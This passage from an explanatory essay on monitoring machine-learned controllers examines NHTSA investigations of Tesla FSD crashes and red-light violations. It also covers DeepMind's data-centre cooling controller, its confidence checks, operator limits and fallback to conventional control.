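It is also unclear how many of the nine crashes involved a controller trained by imitation. Tesla released version 12 to customers in early 2024. According to the release notes, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single network for city streets, trained end to end on millions of video clips. Tesla moved motorway driving to this approach later. In November 2026 it described version 15 as an upgrade to every part of its "end-to-end driving network".

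The fatal crash happened on an interstate in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so the car was probably running the older design, in which neural networks interpreted the images and hand-written code made many of the driving decisions. The crash is therefore weak evidence about problems specific to imitation learning, such as compounding error and causal confusion. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check which design was running in most of the other crashes.

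The case is still relevant to the monitor, because glare can blind a camera regardless of which software uses the image. But the case can't show whether end-to-end training made such crashes more or less likely.

### Running red lights in plain view

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into failures that a visibility monitor would not be expected to catch. Cars with FSD engaged had reportedly driven through red lights, entered lanes of oncoming traffic or gone straight on from turn-only lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

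In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. The cameras may have been working properly. Some complainants reported that the car displayed the wrong traffic signal, which suggests that it misidentified the light. In other cases it may have identified the light correctly but selected the wrong action.

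The two errors call for different monitors. A simple rule can block a plan to enter the junction if the car recognises the red light, but not if it mistakes red for green. Catching the second error would require independent information, such as the movement of other traffic. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for the information the agency needs to tell these cases apart. For each crash, it requests a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the system perceived, whether this was accurate, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver.

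It also examines whether an attentive driver could have intervened. When a car has stopped correctly at a red light, the driver has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car then pulls away, it may be in the path of other traffic within two or three seconds. NHTSA reports that some lane changes into oncoming traffic also gave drivers little warning. These cases suggest that drivers cannot always catch what the automatic monitors miss.

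Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. A fault that recurs in one place is easier to find from fleet records than from a single car's alarms, and once engineers have corrected it, monitors no longer need to detect it. However, somebody has to experience the fault first, and the fix works only if it also reaches other junctions with the same features.

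### Data-centre cooling

Operating records for controllers trained by reinforcement learning are even scarcer than those for cars. The best-known learned controller in industrial use is probably the cooling system that the AI company DeepMind built for its owner, Google. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the 2018 version, which controlled the equipment directly. An earlier version only gave recommendations to human operators.

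Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect future energy use, and the system chooses the settings that should use the least energy within safety constraints. The networks learn to predict energy use from operating data and a separate step picks the action, so the method differs slightly from the training by trial and error described earlier.

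DeepMind's neural cooling controller discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions. It checks the remaining actions against limits the operators have set, and the data centre's local control system then checks them against its own limits. If something goes wrong or an operator steps in, control returns to the conventional rules that ran the building before. DeepMind also restricted the controller to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller savings as a result.

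DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later experiments by DeepMind and Google at two facilities outside Google's own data centres.

This design suits a data centre much better than a car. Temperatures usually change over minutes, so the checks have time to work. Thermometers measure the dangerous quantity directly, whatever the networks predict. The fallback had already run the same building for years, whereas a driver in fog has to take over a fast-moving car with little or no notice.

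The savings show that a learned controller can do useful work inside such limits, but not that the limits were necessary. To show that, DeepMind would have to publish how often the checks rejected an action and an estimate of how hot the building would have become without them. The checks mostly wasted energy if nearly all the rejected actions would have been harmless, but they may have been worth far more than the energy they wasted if a few of those actions would have overheated the servers.
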